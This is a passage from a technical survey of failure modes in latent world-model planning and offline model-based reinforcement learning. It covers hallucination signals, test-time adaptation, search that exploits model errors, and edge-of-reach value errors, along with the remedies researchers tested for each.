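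LeWM also loses much of the information about whether a state is unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues tested how well distance from the training data predicts failure, using a score that is 1 for perfect prediction and 0.5 for guessing. On Push-T, distances between the encoder's internal features scored 0.76, while distances between the latent states used for planning scored 0.44. Their own method, ATLAS, adds a training term that preserves the distances between states, which raised the latent-state score to 0.75. The recovered information may not be what improves planning, because ATLAS also changes how training controls the overall spread of latent states. On TwoRoom, that change alone raised success from 58% to 73.9%, compared with 74% for the full method.

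### Predicting where a world model will fail

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that such failures are mainly a problem of data coverage. They define hallucination as a rollout that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 trajectories (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated control tasks. It includes actions and rewards, and every task has a running simulator for further tests. The trajectories come from expert policies, with and without added noise, from random actions, and from people playing with a keyboard. Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks, following the design of Dreamer 4, and held back the other ten.

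They distinguish three kinds of hallucination, each of which arises at a different stage:

- In *perceptual* hallucination, the encoder misrepresents the scene before any prediction begins. Given a new maze, the model may put the robot and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- In *action-marginalised* hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. Hansen and Wang detect it by shuffling the actions among examples and checking whether the prediction error rises.
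- In *scene-diverging* hallucination, the rollout contains an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Three signals, none of which needs labels or extra training, are meant to reveal these failures while the model runs. The first decodes a predicted latent state $\hat z$ into an image, encodes that image again, and measures the change:

$$u_r = \|\hat z - \mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(\hat z))\| .$$

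A prediction unlike any real encoding tends to change during the round trip. This model produces each prediction by removing noise in several small steps, and the second signal measures how much the estimate still changes between the later steps. The third measures how much predictions differ when they are repeated with different random noise. Hansen and Wang divide all three signals by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise them even when the model is accurate.

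On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal correlated at about −0.80 with rollout quality, defined as how much closer the rollout comes to the real video than repeating the last frame does. Motion may explain part of this correlation, because repeating the last frame works well when little moves, and dividing by motion makes the signals large in those same scenes. Hansen and Wang's comparison gives this some support, since the amount of motion alone scored 0.93 at identifying tasks with diverging rollouts, on the 0.5-to-1 scale described above, and the three signals scored between 0.92 and 0.94. The signals were more clearly useful for finding tasks where the model ignores actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for motion.

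### How much more data helps

Hansen and Wang first kept the existing data but sampled all tasks equally often, because the 20 longest-running tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 shortest only 0.7%. This improved rollouts by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity and made predictions depend more on the actions.

They then collected 50 new trajectories per task from each of several sources. For one source, the planner searched for action sequences with a high round-trip error and executed them, so that the model could learn from the situations it handled worst. The same kind of search that exploits a model's errors can therefore help correct them. Agrawal and colleagues use a related method that needs no new recordings, in which they train the model on inputs altered to make its error large.

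The table shows planning scores (0 to 1) after further training on each source, for the ten new tasks and ten tasks from the original training set.

| Data for further training | New tasks | Original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Search for high round-trip error | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 | 0.355 |
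| Human play | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 | 0.308 |

Acting at random scores 0.118 on the new tasks, so fifty trajectories from the planner's own search brought a real improvement without help from an expert or a person. Even the best result is far from 1.

More data did not always help. On the new tasks, training on random actions made the rollouts far more accurate, from 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame to 2.7 decibels better, yet the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. On the original tasks, training on all the data did worse than training on human play alone. The planner also uses a learned reward and starts its search from a policy trained to imitate recorded actions, so the dynamics model may not have caused every drop. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

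These results support the claim that coverage matters and that well-chosen data help more than a large amount of data collected aimlessly. They do not establish that poor coverage is the main cause of hallucination, because Hansen and Wang did not vary the size or design of the dynamics model. No dataset can cover every action sequence that a search might propose, so the model will always have to generalise to some of them.

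### Adapting the model during the task

If the recordings can't cover everything, the model could keep learning while the robot works. *AdaJEPA* (2026) introduced this approach for latent planners of the kind discussed here. The robot executes the first part of a plan, and the new images show what the model should have predicted. The method adjusts the model slightly to reduce its error on the last few transitions, and the planner searches again. The model returns to its original weights at the start of the next episode. Plain replanning corrects only the starting state, whereas this method is also meant to reduce $e$.

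Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, tested the method with altered images, new object shapes and changed physics. Adapting the dynamics model raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points across eight groups of tests. With new object shapes, the rate rose from 34.7% to 55.2%, but on TwoRoom with altered images it fell from 61.0% to 57.6%.

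Mete and colleagues also point out that the model learns only about actions the robot executes. If it wrongly predicts that a good route is blocked, the planner avoids the route and no new data correct the mistake. Overly favourable predictions are easier to correct, because the planner acts on them and the results expose the error. They therefore make the model deliberately optimistic. Each adjustment fits recent transitions and also lowers the predicted cost of the candidate plans. This raised the average gain to 13.5 points, though it did not help on TwoRoom either. Reversing the sign to make the model pessimistic gave worse results than plain adaptation on both tasks where they tried it. Optimism suits a simulator, where a failed attempt only wastes time, but it would be much riskier where a wrong action can cause lasting damage.

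Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *GOALPOST* that adaptation helps mainly by shifting the model's predictions for all candidate plans by the same amount, rather than by teaching it how the unfamiliar situation works. They used PushObj, a version of Push-T with several object shapes. On four of the shapes, adaptation raised success from 34.1% to 59.6%. At each replanning step, they split the change in the model's predictions into a shift common to all candidates and a remainder that differed between them. Adding only the common shift to the original model's predictions recovered 94% of the gain. Removing that shift from the adapted model's predictions left no detectable gain.

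Like the common errors that Min and colleagues studied, such a shift has the same effect as moving the goal, so adaptation worked mainly by changing where the planner aimed. On the planner's own candidates, the common part of the prediction error fell by 22.3%, while the part that depends on the action fell by only 3.0%. The error on recordings that the method had not used hardly changed. Quadrupling the learning rate raised that error by 29% to 106%, depending on the shape, but increased the gain in success to 29.9 points.

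The direction of the shift matters. Random shifts of the same size did not help, and reversing the shift lowered success below that of the original model. On PushObj, adding the average of the recent prediction errors to every new prediction recovered 78% of the gain without changing the model. This correction gave no detectable gain with LeWM. Control engineers have long used a similar method to cancel constant disturbances.

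The pattern is common but not universal. Zou and colleagues found 32 combinations of model, task and method in which adaptation gained at least 5 points. Adding the common shift helped in all of them, but removing it took away most of the gain in only 18. In most of the others, the data were too imprecise to tell. With the optimistic method on LeWM, the remainder alone produced almost the whole gain, so that method does change how the model compares actions. Adaptation also gained less when the starting model was better. After further training, the unadapted model reached 43.3% on PushObj, and adaptation added 15.5 points instead of 25.4.

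All of these results concern planners that measure distance to a goal image and so have a goal that can be moved, unlike planners with a fixed reward network. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) studies adaptation without a goal image. Its method keeps adjustments from one episode to the next, which gives the model more time to learn changed dynamics. Any such method still learns only from transitions that have already happened, so the robot acts on the uncorrected model the first time a plan leads somewhere unfamiliar.

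## When a longer search produces a worse plan

Each extra round of search usually raises the plan's predicted reward. If part of that gain comes from errors in the dynamics model, the true reward can stop rising, or fall, while the predicted reward keeps rising. Ordinary tests don't reveal this, because they execute only the final plan.

### Executing the plan after every round

After each of CEM's 30 rounds, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator and recorded whether it reached the goal. On Wall with DINO-WM, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 rounds, the success rate was 28%. Sampling 900 candidates per round instead of 300 gave 45%, which is not significantly better than 39%.

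The net fall understates how many working plans the search abandons, because problems that CEM solves late make up for some that it loses. Tian and colleagues count the losses directly. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed, by analogy with images that fool a classifier. Their *adversarial rate* is

$$\frac{\text{problems solved after some round but not after the last}}{\text{problems solved after at least one round}} .$$

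On Wall, CEM ended with a failing plan for 52% of the problems where it had found a working plan at some point during the search. Since its final success rate was 39%, it must have found a working plan for about 81% of all the problems.

Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the rate ranged from 0% to 68%, and was highest for MPPI with DINO-WM on Wall. CEM with LeWM lost 47% on Reacher, a task that involves controlling a two-jointed arm. With JEPA-WM, another released model that predicts DINOv2 features, MPPI lost 32% on Wall and CEM lost 14%. MPPI with LeWM lost 17% on Cube. Six combinations had rates of at most 8%, including CEM with DINO-WM, which lost nothing on Push-T or on PointMaze, where a ball must roll through a maze.

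The adversarial rate leaves out problems for which the planner never had a working plan, so it misses any search that went wrong from the start because of the model. It may also include some bad luck, since a plan that barely succeeds can fail after a tiny change. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the large net fall on Wall. The net fall was much smaller on Cube, where CEM's success rate dropped from 68% at the best round to 64% at the end, and on TwoRoom, where it dropped from 80% to 77%.

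Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from single rounds on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. CEM was therefore choosing mostly on model error late in the search. This is to be expected from the optimiser's curse once the remaining candidates have become similar in true value.

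### Longer searches in other planners

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, looked for the smallest search that would do about as well as the full one. They tested 16 pairs of model and task, all with replanning. For each pair, they picked a search budget on one set of episodes and tested it on 100 others. The chosen budgets averaged 30% of the full budget, and in 14 of the 16 pairs the success rate was at most 2 percentage points lower than with the full budget.

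Some pairs of system and task did better with a shorter search. LeWM on Cube succeeded in 74% of episodes with four rounds of CEM and 71% with 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was much clearer for INTACT, which starts its search from actions proposed by a trained network. On Reacher, it solved all 100 episodes with one round of search but only 85 with 30. The extra rounds probably moved the plan away from good starting actions, though Li and colleagues did not test the cause. Other pairs needed most of their search. LeWM needed 80% of the full budget on Reacher, and a faster version of LeWM fell from 95% to 89% success on Push-T when Li and colleagues cut its budget to 27%.

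Two planners that choose different first actions then face different situations, which complicates comparisons of whole episodes. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, avoided this by varying the number of updates for a single decision. Each run replayed the same ten commands on Push-T, then let a small trained network improve the next plan with 4, 8 or 12 updates. All later searches used 8 updates. The task succeeded in 9 of 16 contexts with 4 updates, in 8 contexts with 8 updates, and in 7 contexts with 12 updates.

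The 16 contexts came from eight scenes, each run with two related models, and the number of updates made a difference in only one scene. With one model, the plan from 4 updates had a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded, while the plans from 8 and 12 updates had a predicted cost of 10.3 and failed. With the other model, the plans from 4 and 8 updates had a predicted cost of 21.7 and succeeded, while the plan from 12 updates had a predicted cost of 7.5 and failed.

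Chen's experiment shows that extra search at one decision can turn a success into a failure, but a single scene can't show how often this happens. The experiment also doesn't identify the cause. Chen lists four possible explanations: wrong predictions, a latent distance that poorly reflects the task, unfamiliar actions and later decisions.

### Why the failed plans look ordinary

One possible remedy is to clip the actions, forcing each one into the range found in the training data. Clipping raised the success rate of CEM's final plan from 39% to 52% on Wall, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. Almost all the planned actions on Cube were already within the training range, so clipping changed few of them.

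Another option is to reject plans whose predicted states lie too far from the training data, but this check can miss bad plans. The planner searches for actions whose predicted final state resembles the goal, and the goal's latent state is the encoding of a real image, so a better search makes the predicted final state more ordinary. This explains why most of the failed Cube plans had predicted final states as close to the training data as a real image is. The robot could reach those states, but not with the planned actions.

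Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the training data. On this task, DINO-WM receives the robot's recorded position along with the image. The robot moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicts that an action changes the position by half the true amount. The adversarial plans exploit this error with oversized actions. The model's validation loss, its error on data kept out of training, looked normal.

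Correcting the positions and continuing to train the model raised CEM's success rate to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. A second correction, which used positions read from the images, gave a success rate of 85% and an adversarial rate of 3%. The extra training alone does not explain the improvement, because on a set of 50 problems the same training reached 42% success with the original positions and 84% with the corrected ones.

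So the worst of the failures with CEM came from errors in the training data, which the model had learned well, and did not depend on unfamiliar situations. A test for unfamiliar inputs can't find such an error because every recording contains it. However, the error is specific to the Wall data, so it can't explain the failures on Cube and Reacher.

### Reading the actions back from the prediction

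In an adversarial plan, the predicted states don't match the actions that are supposed to produce them, so Tian and colleagues test for this mismatch. They train a small network $g$ on the recorded data to estimate the action that led from one latent state to the next. During planning, they apply $g$ to the predicted states and compare its estimates with the actions in the plan. If a plan contains a long move to the right but the predicted states look like the result of a short one, the estimated action differs from the planned one.

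The network can't recover every detail of the actions. Each prediction covers a block of five actions, and a robot that goes left and then right can end up in the same place as one that goes right and then left. The network therefore estimates only the sum $s(a_t)$ of the five actions in block $a_t$. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in these sums. A version that tried to estimate the five actions separately did no better than always guessing the average. The mismatch for a whole plan is

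$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\|^2 ,$$

and the planner minimises the predicted cost $\hat c$ plus a penalty for the mismatch:

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a), \qquad \lambda = \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round, which puts the two terms on the same scale. Tian and colleagues chose the weight $\beta$ from four values, using about 50 separate problems per task. They call the method a round-trip check. Unlike Hansen and Wang's round trip, it goes from actions to states and back, with no decoded image in between.

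The check can be imperfect, as long as it raises the cost of adversarial plans by more than their false advantage. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and the best working plan has 0.5. With $\lambda = 2$, the planner prefers the working plan if the adversarial plan's mismatch exceeds the working plan's by more than 0.1.

The table shows the seven combinations in which Tian and colleagues judged that the planner needed repair. The figures are the final plan's success rates, in per cent, without replanning.

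| Model | Task | Planner | Planner alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 39 | 76 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 24 | 55 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 71 | 75 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 56 | 94 |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 64 | 79 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 62 | 72 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 37 | 41 |

Five of the seven gains are statistically significant. The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time and requires no change to the world model. On Wall with DINO-WM and CEM, it also outperformed stopping the search at the best round (56%) and penalising disagreement within an ensemble of five predictors (61%). The gain on Reacher may be small because the actions there are joint torques, and the sum of five torques is a poorer guide to the resulting motion than the sum of five steps.

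Where the adversarial rate was low, the check brought no significant gain and sometimes seemed to do harm. Success fell from 67% to 52% on Push-T with JEPA-WM, from 100% to 92% on PointMaze, and from 86% to 80% on TwoRoom with MPPI. Across 14 settings, the adversarial rate had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gain from the check. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the rate first and omitting the check when it is low.

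The fourteenth setting was a corrected version of LeWM's TwoRoom model. Recomputing the statistics the network uses to normalise its internal values cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012. The more accurate model had a slightly higher adversarial rate (10%, against 7% before), and CEM did no better with it (76%, against 77%). With the check, CEM reached 85%.

The check probably slows the decline on Wall without ending it. Success with the check fell from 76% after 30 rounds to 65% after 60. The network $g$ is also a trained model with errors, so a long enough search may find plans that exploit errors in both networks at once. On Cube, success with the check did not fall, reaching 82% after 60 rounds.

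### Gradient-based planning and retraining

A gradient-based planner can lower the predicted cost by choosing actions that improve the model's prediction but not the real outcome. Agrawal and colleagues compared DINO-WM's one-step predictions with the simulator's results. On Push-T, prediction errors were larger for actions chosen by gradient descent than for the expert's actions.

They also measured what they call the model-simulator gap, the difference between a plan's performance in the model and in the simulator. Over 50 PointMaze trajectories, gradient-based planning produced a clear gap and CEM almost none. One likely reason is that CEM returns the average of 30 good candidates. If a plan scores well only because its exact action values trigger a model error, averaging it with other plans will usually prevent the error.

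Agrawal and colleagues then tried two ways of retraining the model. *Online World Modeling* runs the gradient-based planner, executes its plans in the simulator and adds the results to the training data, so the model learns what happens after the kind of actions the planner chooses. This requires a simulator, which can be slow. On Wall, simulating 25 steps took 4.5 seconds, while the world model predicted them in 0.03 seconds.

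*Adversarial World Modeling* uses only the existing recordings. For each recorded transition, it looks for small changes $\delta_z$ to the latent state and $\delta_a$ to the action that make the prediction as wrong as possible, and trains the model to predict the original next state anyway:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_z|\le\epsilon_z,\;|\delta_a|\le\epsilon_a} \| f(z_t+\delta_z,\, a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1}\|^2\right].$$

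Agrawal and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with one gradient step from a random starting point, which doubles the number of gradient computations in training. The limits $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ are small fractions of the normal spread of the data. Large changes to the latent state made planning worse, perhaps because the altered state represented a different scene.

The table gives success rates in per cent with replanning, on 50 problems per task. Agrawal and colleagues did not test the online method on Reacher.

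| Task | Original model, gradient | Online, gradient | Adversarial, gradient | Original model, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

With adversarial training, gradient-based planning matched or beat CEM on all four tasks, and took about a tenth of the time on the three that Agrawal and colleagues timed. On a task where a robot arm arranges a rope, the training raised gradient-based planning's score from 17.7 to 39.5 out of 100, the same as CEM's. It also raised LeWM's success rate with gradient descent from 72% to 82% on Push-T and from 74% to 80% on Wall. Each task had only 50 problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

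The online method did not close the model-simulator gap on PointMaze, while adversarial training did. This is surprising, because the online method trains on the true results of the planner's own choices. Correcting the errors behind one set of plans may leave other errors nearby, which the planner then finds. Adversarial training instead makes the predictions change less around every recorded transition, so gradient descent has fewer sharp errors to follow. However, it gives the model no new information about how the environment behaves, and it only affects predictions near the recorded transitions.

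The near absence of a gap under CEM and the high adversarial rates on Wall come from different tasks. On PointMaze, Tian and colleagues also found an adversarial rate of 0% for CEM with DINO-WM. On Wall, Agrawal and colleagues could not reproduce the 74% that Zhou and colleagues had reported for a single CEM plan, and obtained 32%, close to the 39% that Tian and colleagues measured. CEM's averaging may protect it against errors that depend on exact action values, but it does not protect against a broad error such as the wrong scale of movement on Wall, which favours all large actions and so remains after averaging.

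### Telling a model error from a failed search

When a plan fails, the model may have overrated it, or the search may have missed a better plan that the model would have ranked higher. A longer search can help in the second case but may produce a worse plan in the first. Jia and colleagues distinguished the two cases by having the model score a plan already known to work.

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, developed a method that needs no known solution. They keep the model, the cost and the number of candidates the same and run a second planner. Let $F(M,P)$ be the failure rate of planner $P$ with model $M$. They define the model error as the lowest failure rate that any such planner could achieve, and the search error of the released planner $P_0$ as the rest:

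$$E_{\text{model}} = \inf_P F(M,P), \qquad E_{\text{search}} = F(M,P_0) - E_{\text{model}} .$$

Nobody can test every planner, but any second planner $P_1$ gives a bound, because the model can't have forced a failure that $P_1$ avoids:

$$E_{\text{search}} \;\ge\; F(M,P_0) - F(M,P_1) .$$

Their second planner is a version of CEM that draws one action per block and repeats it five times. Ordinary CEM draws the five actions in a block independently, so the random moves largely cancel. The average of five such draws has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.89 for the block averages in the Push-T recordings, so the first round of ordinary CEM contains few of the sustained movements common in the data.

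Yin and colleagues compared the two planners on Push-T, Wall and PointMaze using DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and DDP-WM, a successor to DINO-WM with a different predictor. The new planner reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were search errors, or 38% at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. The gain depended on the larger movements. On DDP-WM, the new planner failed 44 times when it started with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 36 times for ordinary CEM and 18 for the full version.

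Here, "search error" covers any failure that another planner avoids, including failures in which the first planner chose a plan that the model scored too highly. With DINO-WM on Wall, the new planner reduced failures from 13 to 2 in 150 episodes, so by this definition the model error is at most 1.3%. Yet Tian and colleagues showed that the released model's predictions are off by a factor of two for every movement on that task. A model can therefore have a low model error in Yin and colleagues' sense and still be inaccurate, as long as some planner succeeds despite its mistakes.

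We can tell the two cases apart by comparing a plan's predicted cost with the cost it reaches when executed. Yin and colleagues did this on 24 Push-T problems with JEPA-WM. They also tested NG, a planner that executes the single candidate with the best predicted score instead of an average. The costs in the table are medians, and the third column gives the share of five-step movements outside the range of the training data.

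| Actions within a block | Planner | Outside training range | Predicted cost | Reached cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | CEM | 0% | 0.089 | 0.147 | 17 |
| Independent | NG | 5.6% | 0.123 | 0.278 | 11 |
| Repeated | CEM | 0.7% | 0.075 | 0.081 | 21 |
| Repeated | NG | 35.4% | 0.132 | 0.535 | 6 |

Repeating the actions helped CEM find better plans, and their predicted costs were nearly right. The same change led NG to choose large, unfamiliar movements that the model overrated, and the cost it reached was four times the predicted cost. This difference supports the idea that averaging protects CEM from some of the model's errors. A change to the search can therefore help one planner find good plans while making another more likely to choose plans the model overrates.

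A plan can also fail despite reaching a low true cost if the latent distance doesn't capture what the task requires. Push-T counts as solved only when both the block and the pusher are in place. In 18 of ordinary CEM's 34 failures with JEPA-WM, the block ended close to its goal but the pusher did not. The new planner had only 5 such failures, so better search solved much of this problem too.

### What replanning hides

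Most published success rates come from tests with replanning, in which a later plan can make up for a bad first one, so they can understate how often the first plan fails. Yin and colleagues counted the failures that remained after each plan in 600 episodes on Wall and PointMaze, with DINO-WM and DDP-WM. Ordinary CEM failed in 179 episodes (30%) after the first plan but in only 33 (5.5%) after the third. Replanning helped much less on Push-T, where it reduced the failures of ordinary CEM with DDP-WM from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes.

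The tests by Tian and colleagues on Wall show the same effect. After the first plan alone, the round-trip check raised CEM's success rate from 54% to 66%. With replanning, the rate was 88% without the check and 89% with it, so its benefit barely shows. The standard test on Wall also hides the damage from a longer search, because it stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get much worse. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

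Replanning can also make a usable model look bad. A planner may predict five steps ahead but execute only the first one or two before it searches again. If the cost depends only on the fifth predicted state, the planner optimises for a point in the plan that the robot never reaches. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that this mismatch caused failures that seemed to come from the model. Scoring the state at the end of the executed steps repaired performance on Push-T and TwoRoom, and scoring every state along the way helped on a wider set of tasks.

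Neither change was enough when the robot had to take a detour through a distant door. With the best cost function based on latent states, the robot succeeded 26.5% of the time. Giving the robot intermediate waypoints and a separate controller to reach them raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%.

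## Failures that remain when the dynamics are exact

Most of the failures so far began with a wrong prediction of what an action does. But even a perfect dynamics model covers only the $H$ steps that the planner looks ahead. For everything after that, systems such as TD-MPC2 rely on a learned value function $\hat V$, and score a plan as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^H \hat V(s_H).$$

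If the dynamics and the rewards are exact, the first part is correct and any error is in the second.

### What an error at the horizon can cost

Suppose $\hat V$ is off by at most $\epsilon$ in any state. Every plan's score is then off by at most $\gamma^H\epsilon$, so even a perfect search can choose a plan that is worse than the best one by $2\gamma^H\epsilon$. If the robot executes the whole plan before searching again, the next loss comes $H$ steps later and counts only $\gamma^H$ times as much. The total loss is at most

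$$2\gamma^H\epsilon\,(1+\gamma^H+\gamma^{2H}+\dots) = \frac{2\gamma^H\epsilon}{1-\gamma^H},$$

which is the bound given in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018). With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, it is about 39 for a horizon of 5 steps, 3.1 for 50 steps and 0.3 for 200.

A longer horizon makes the planner less dependent on the value function. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025), lengthening the horizon improved control of a robot arm with both value functions tested. With a learned dynamics model, however, a longer rollout also accumulates more prediction error. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound that includes both the model's error and the value function's, but notes that the sizes of these errors are usually unknown, so the best horizon usually can't be calculated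 in advance.

### Methods that failed when given the true dynamics

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the dynamics model is perfect but the rollouts stay short. They studied systems that train a policy and a value function inside a dynamics model, using only recorded data from the real task. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and stops after a few steps (one or five in their method) so that prediction errors don't accumulate. Most such systems also subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain.

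Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty became zero and all the penalty methods became the same procedure. The table shows the results for three simulated bodies that run, hop or walk. The recordings came from a half-trained policy (medium), from its training history (mixed), or partly from an expert (medium-expert). A score of 100 matches an expert. MOBILE was the strongest penalty method, and RAVL is the remedy proposed by Sims and colleagues.

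| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
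| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Under the true dynamics, the existing methods' scores fell by 84% to 96% on five of the nine datasets, but two of the Halfcheetah scores hardly changed. Sims and colleagues write that the methods "completely fail", which is accurate for those five datasets.

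Replacing the learned model with the exact dynamics removed the penalty along with the model errors, so the penalty must have been preventing some other failure. Without a penalty, value estimates also exploded under the learned model, passing $10^{10}$ on the Walker2d medium-expert data. Errors in the predicted rewards can't explain this, because the rewards would have had to be around $10^8$ per step, and the model's rewards averaged 3.96 on that dataset, the same as the true ones.

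### Edge-of-reach states

The cause lies in how the value function learns. Training repeatedly applies the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ is the policy. The update corrects the estimate at $s$ and trusts the estimate at $s'$. The last state of a rollout appears only as $s'$, so that rollout never corrects its value. This does no harm if other rollouts pass through the same state earlier.

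An *edge-of-reach state* is one that rollouts can reach only at their final step. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, and $k$ the length of the rollouts. Then $s$ is edge-of-reach if $\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0$ for some policy, but $\rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0$ for every policy and every $t < k$. More rollouts don't help, because any rollout that reaches $s$ ends there, before an action is taken from it.

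For example, take a corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, where a robot can either stay or move one place to the right. It earns 1 for each step it stays at position 0 and nothing elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at position 0 forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and position 3 is worth nothing. All rollouts start at position 0 and last three steps, so position 3 is edge-of-reach. Suppose the untrained network happens to give it a value of 20. The updates then carry that value backwards:

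- Moving right from position 2 gets a value of $0.9 \times 20 = 18$.
- Moving right from position 1 gets $0.9 \times 18 = 16.2$.
- Moving right from position 0 gets $0.9 \times 16.2 = 14.58$.

Staying at position 0 for one more step gets $1 + 0.9 \times 14.58 = 14.12$, which is less than 14.58. The robot therefore walks to position 3 and earns nothing, even though the model predicted every movement and reward correctly. Sims and colleagues prove that, in general, an error $\epsilon$ at the last state adds an error of $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ at step $t$.

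The error can also compound, because one network estimates the values of all states. Suppose that raising the value at position 2 also raises the value at position 3, which stays 1.2 times as high. Each update then multiplies the value at position 2 by $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$. If that value starts at 18, it passes $10^{10}$ after about 260 updates.

Sims and colleagues observed this failure in a simple environment with exact dynamics, where a point moves on a plane and rollouts last 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved at first, then headed for states whose values no data had corrected, and finally stopped responding to the reward. Correcting the values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states sampled, completely solved the problem. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because the experiment changed only the suspected cause.

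### The remedy and its results

The true values are not available in practice, so *Reach-Aware Value Learning* (RAVL) trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s', \pi(s')).$$

The networks' estimates differ most for states whose values no data have corrected. In the corridor, ten networks might give position 3 values between −5 and 20. The update uses the lowest value, −5, so walking there no longer looks attractive. Where training has covered a state well, the estimates are close and taking the lowest changes little. RAVL used ten networks on every dataset except one, which needed 30, and added a term that keeps the networks different.

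Averaged over the nine datasets, RAVL scored 93.8 with the learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics, while MOBILE fell from 96.7 to 38.5. RAVL is therefore no better than the best penalty method when the model is imperfect, but it doesn't break down with the true dynamics. However, Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of the added term for the true dynamics, and the penalty methods had no equivalent setting left to tune.

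Sims and colleagues also argue that uncertainty penalties worked by accident, since a dynamics model tends to be uncertain far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also lie. The correlation between one such penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was only 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, so the penalties are at best a rough substitute. They point out that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks. Model errors may matter more on harder tasks.

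### What later studies found

If the short rollouts cause the failure, longer ones should reduce it even with a learned model. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested this without an uncertainty penalty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They trained 100 dynamics models and ended a rollout only when the models' disagreement passed a threshold. The highest threshold they used was the largest disagreement found in the recordings. With that threshold, many rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps and the average score on 12 locomotion datasets was 80.1. Lower thresholds gave shorter rollouts and average scores of 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5.

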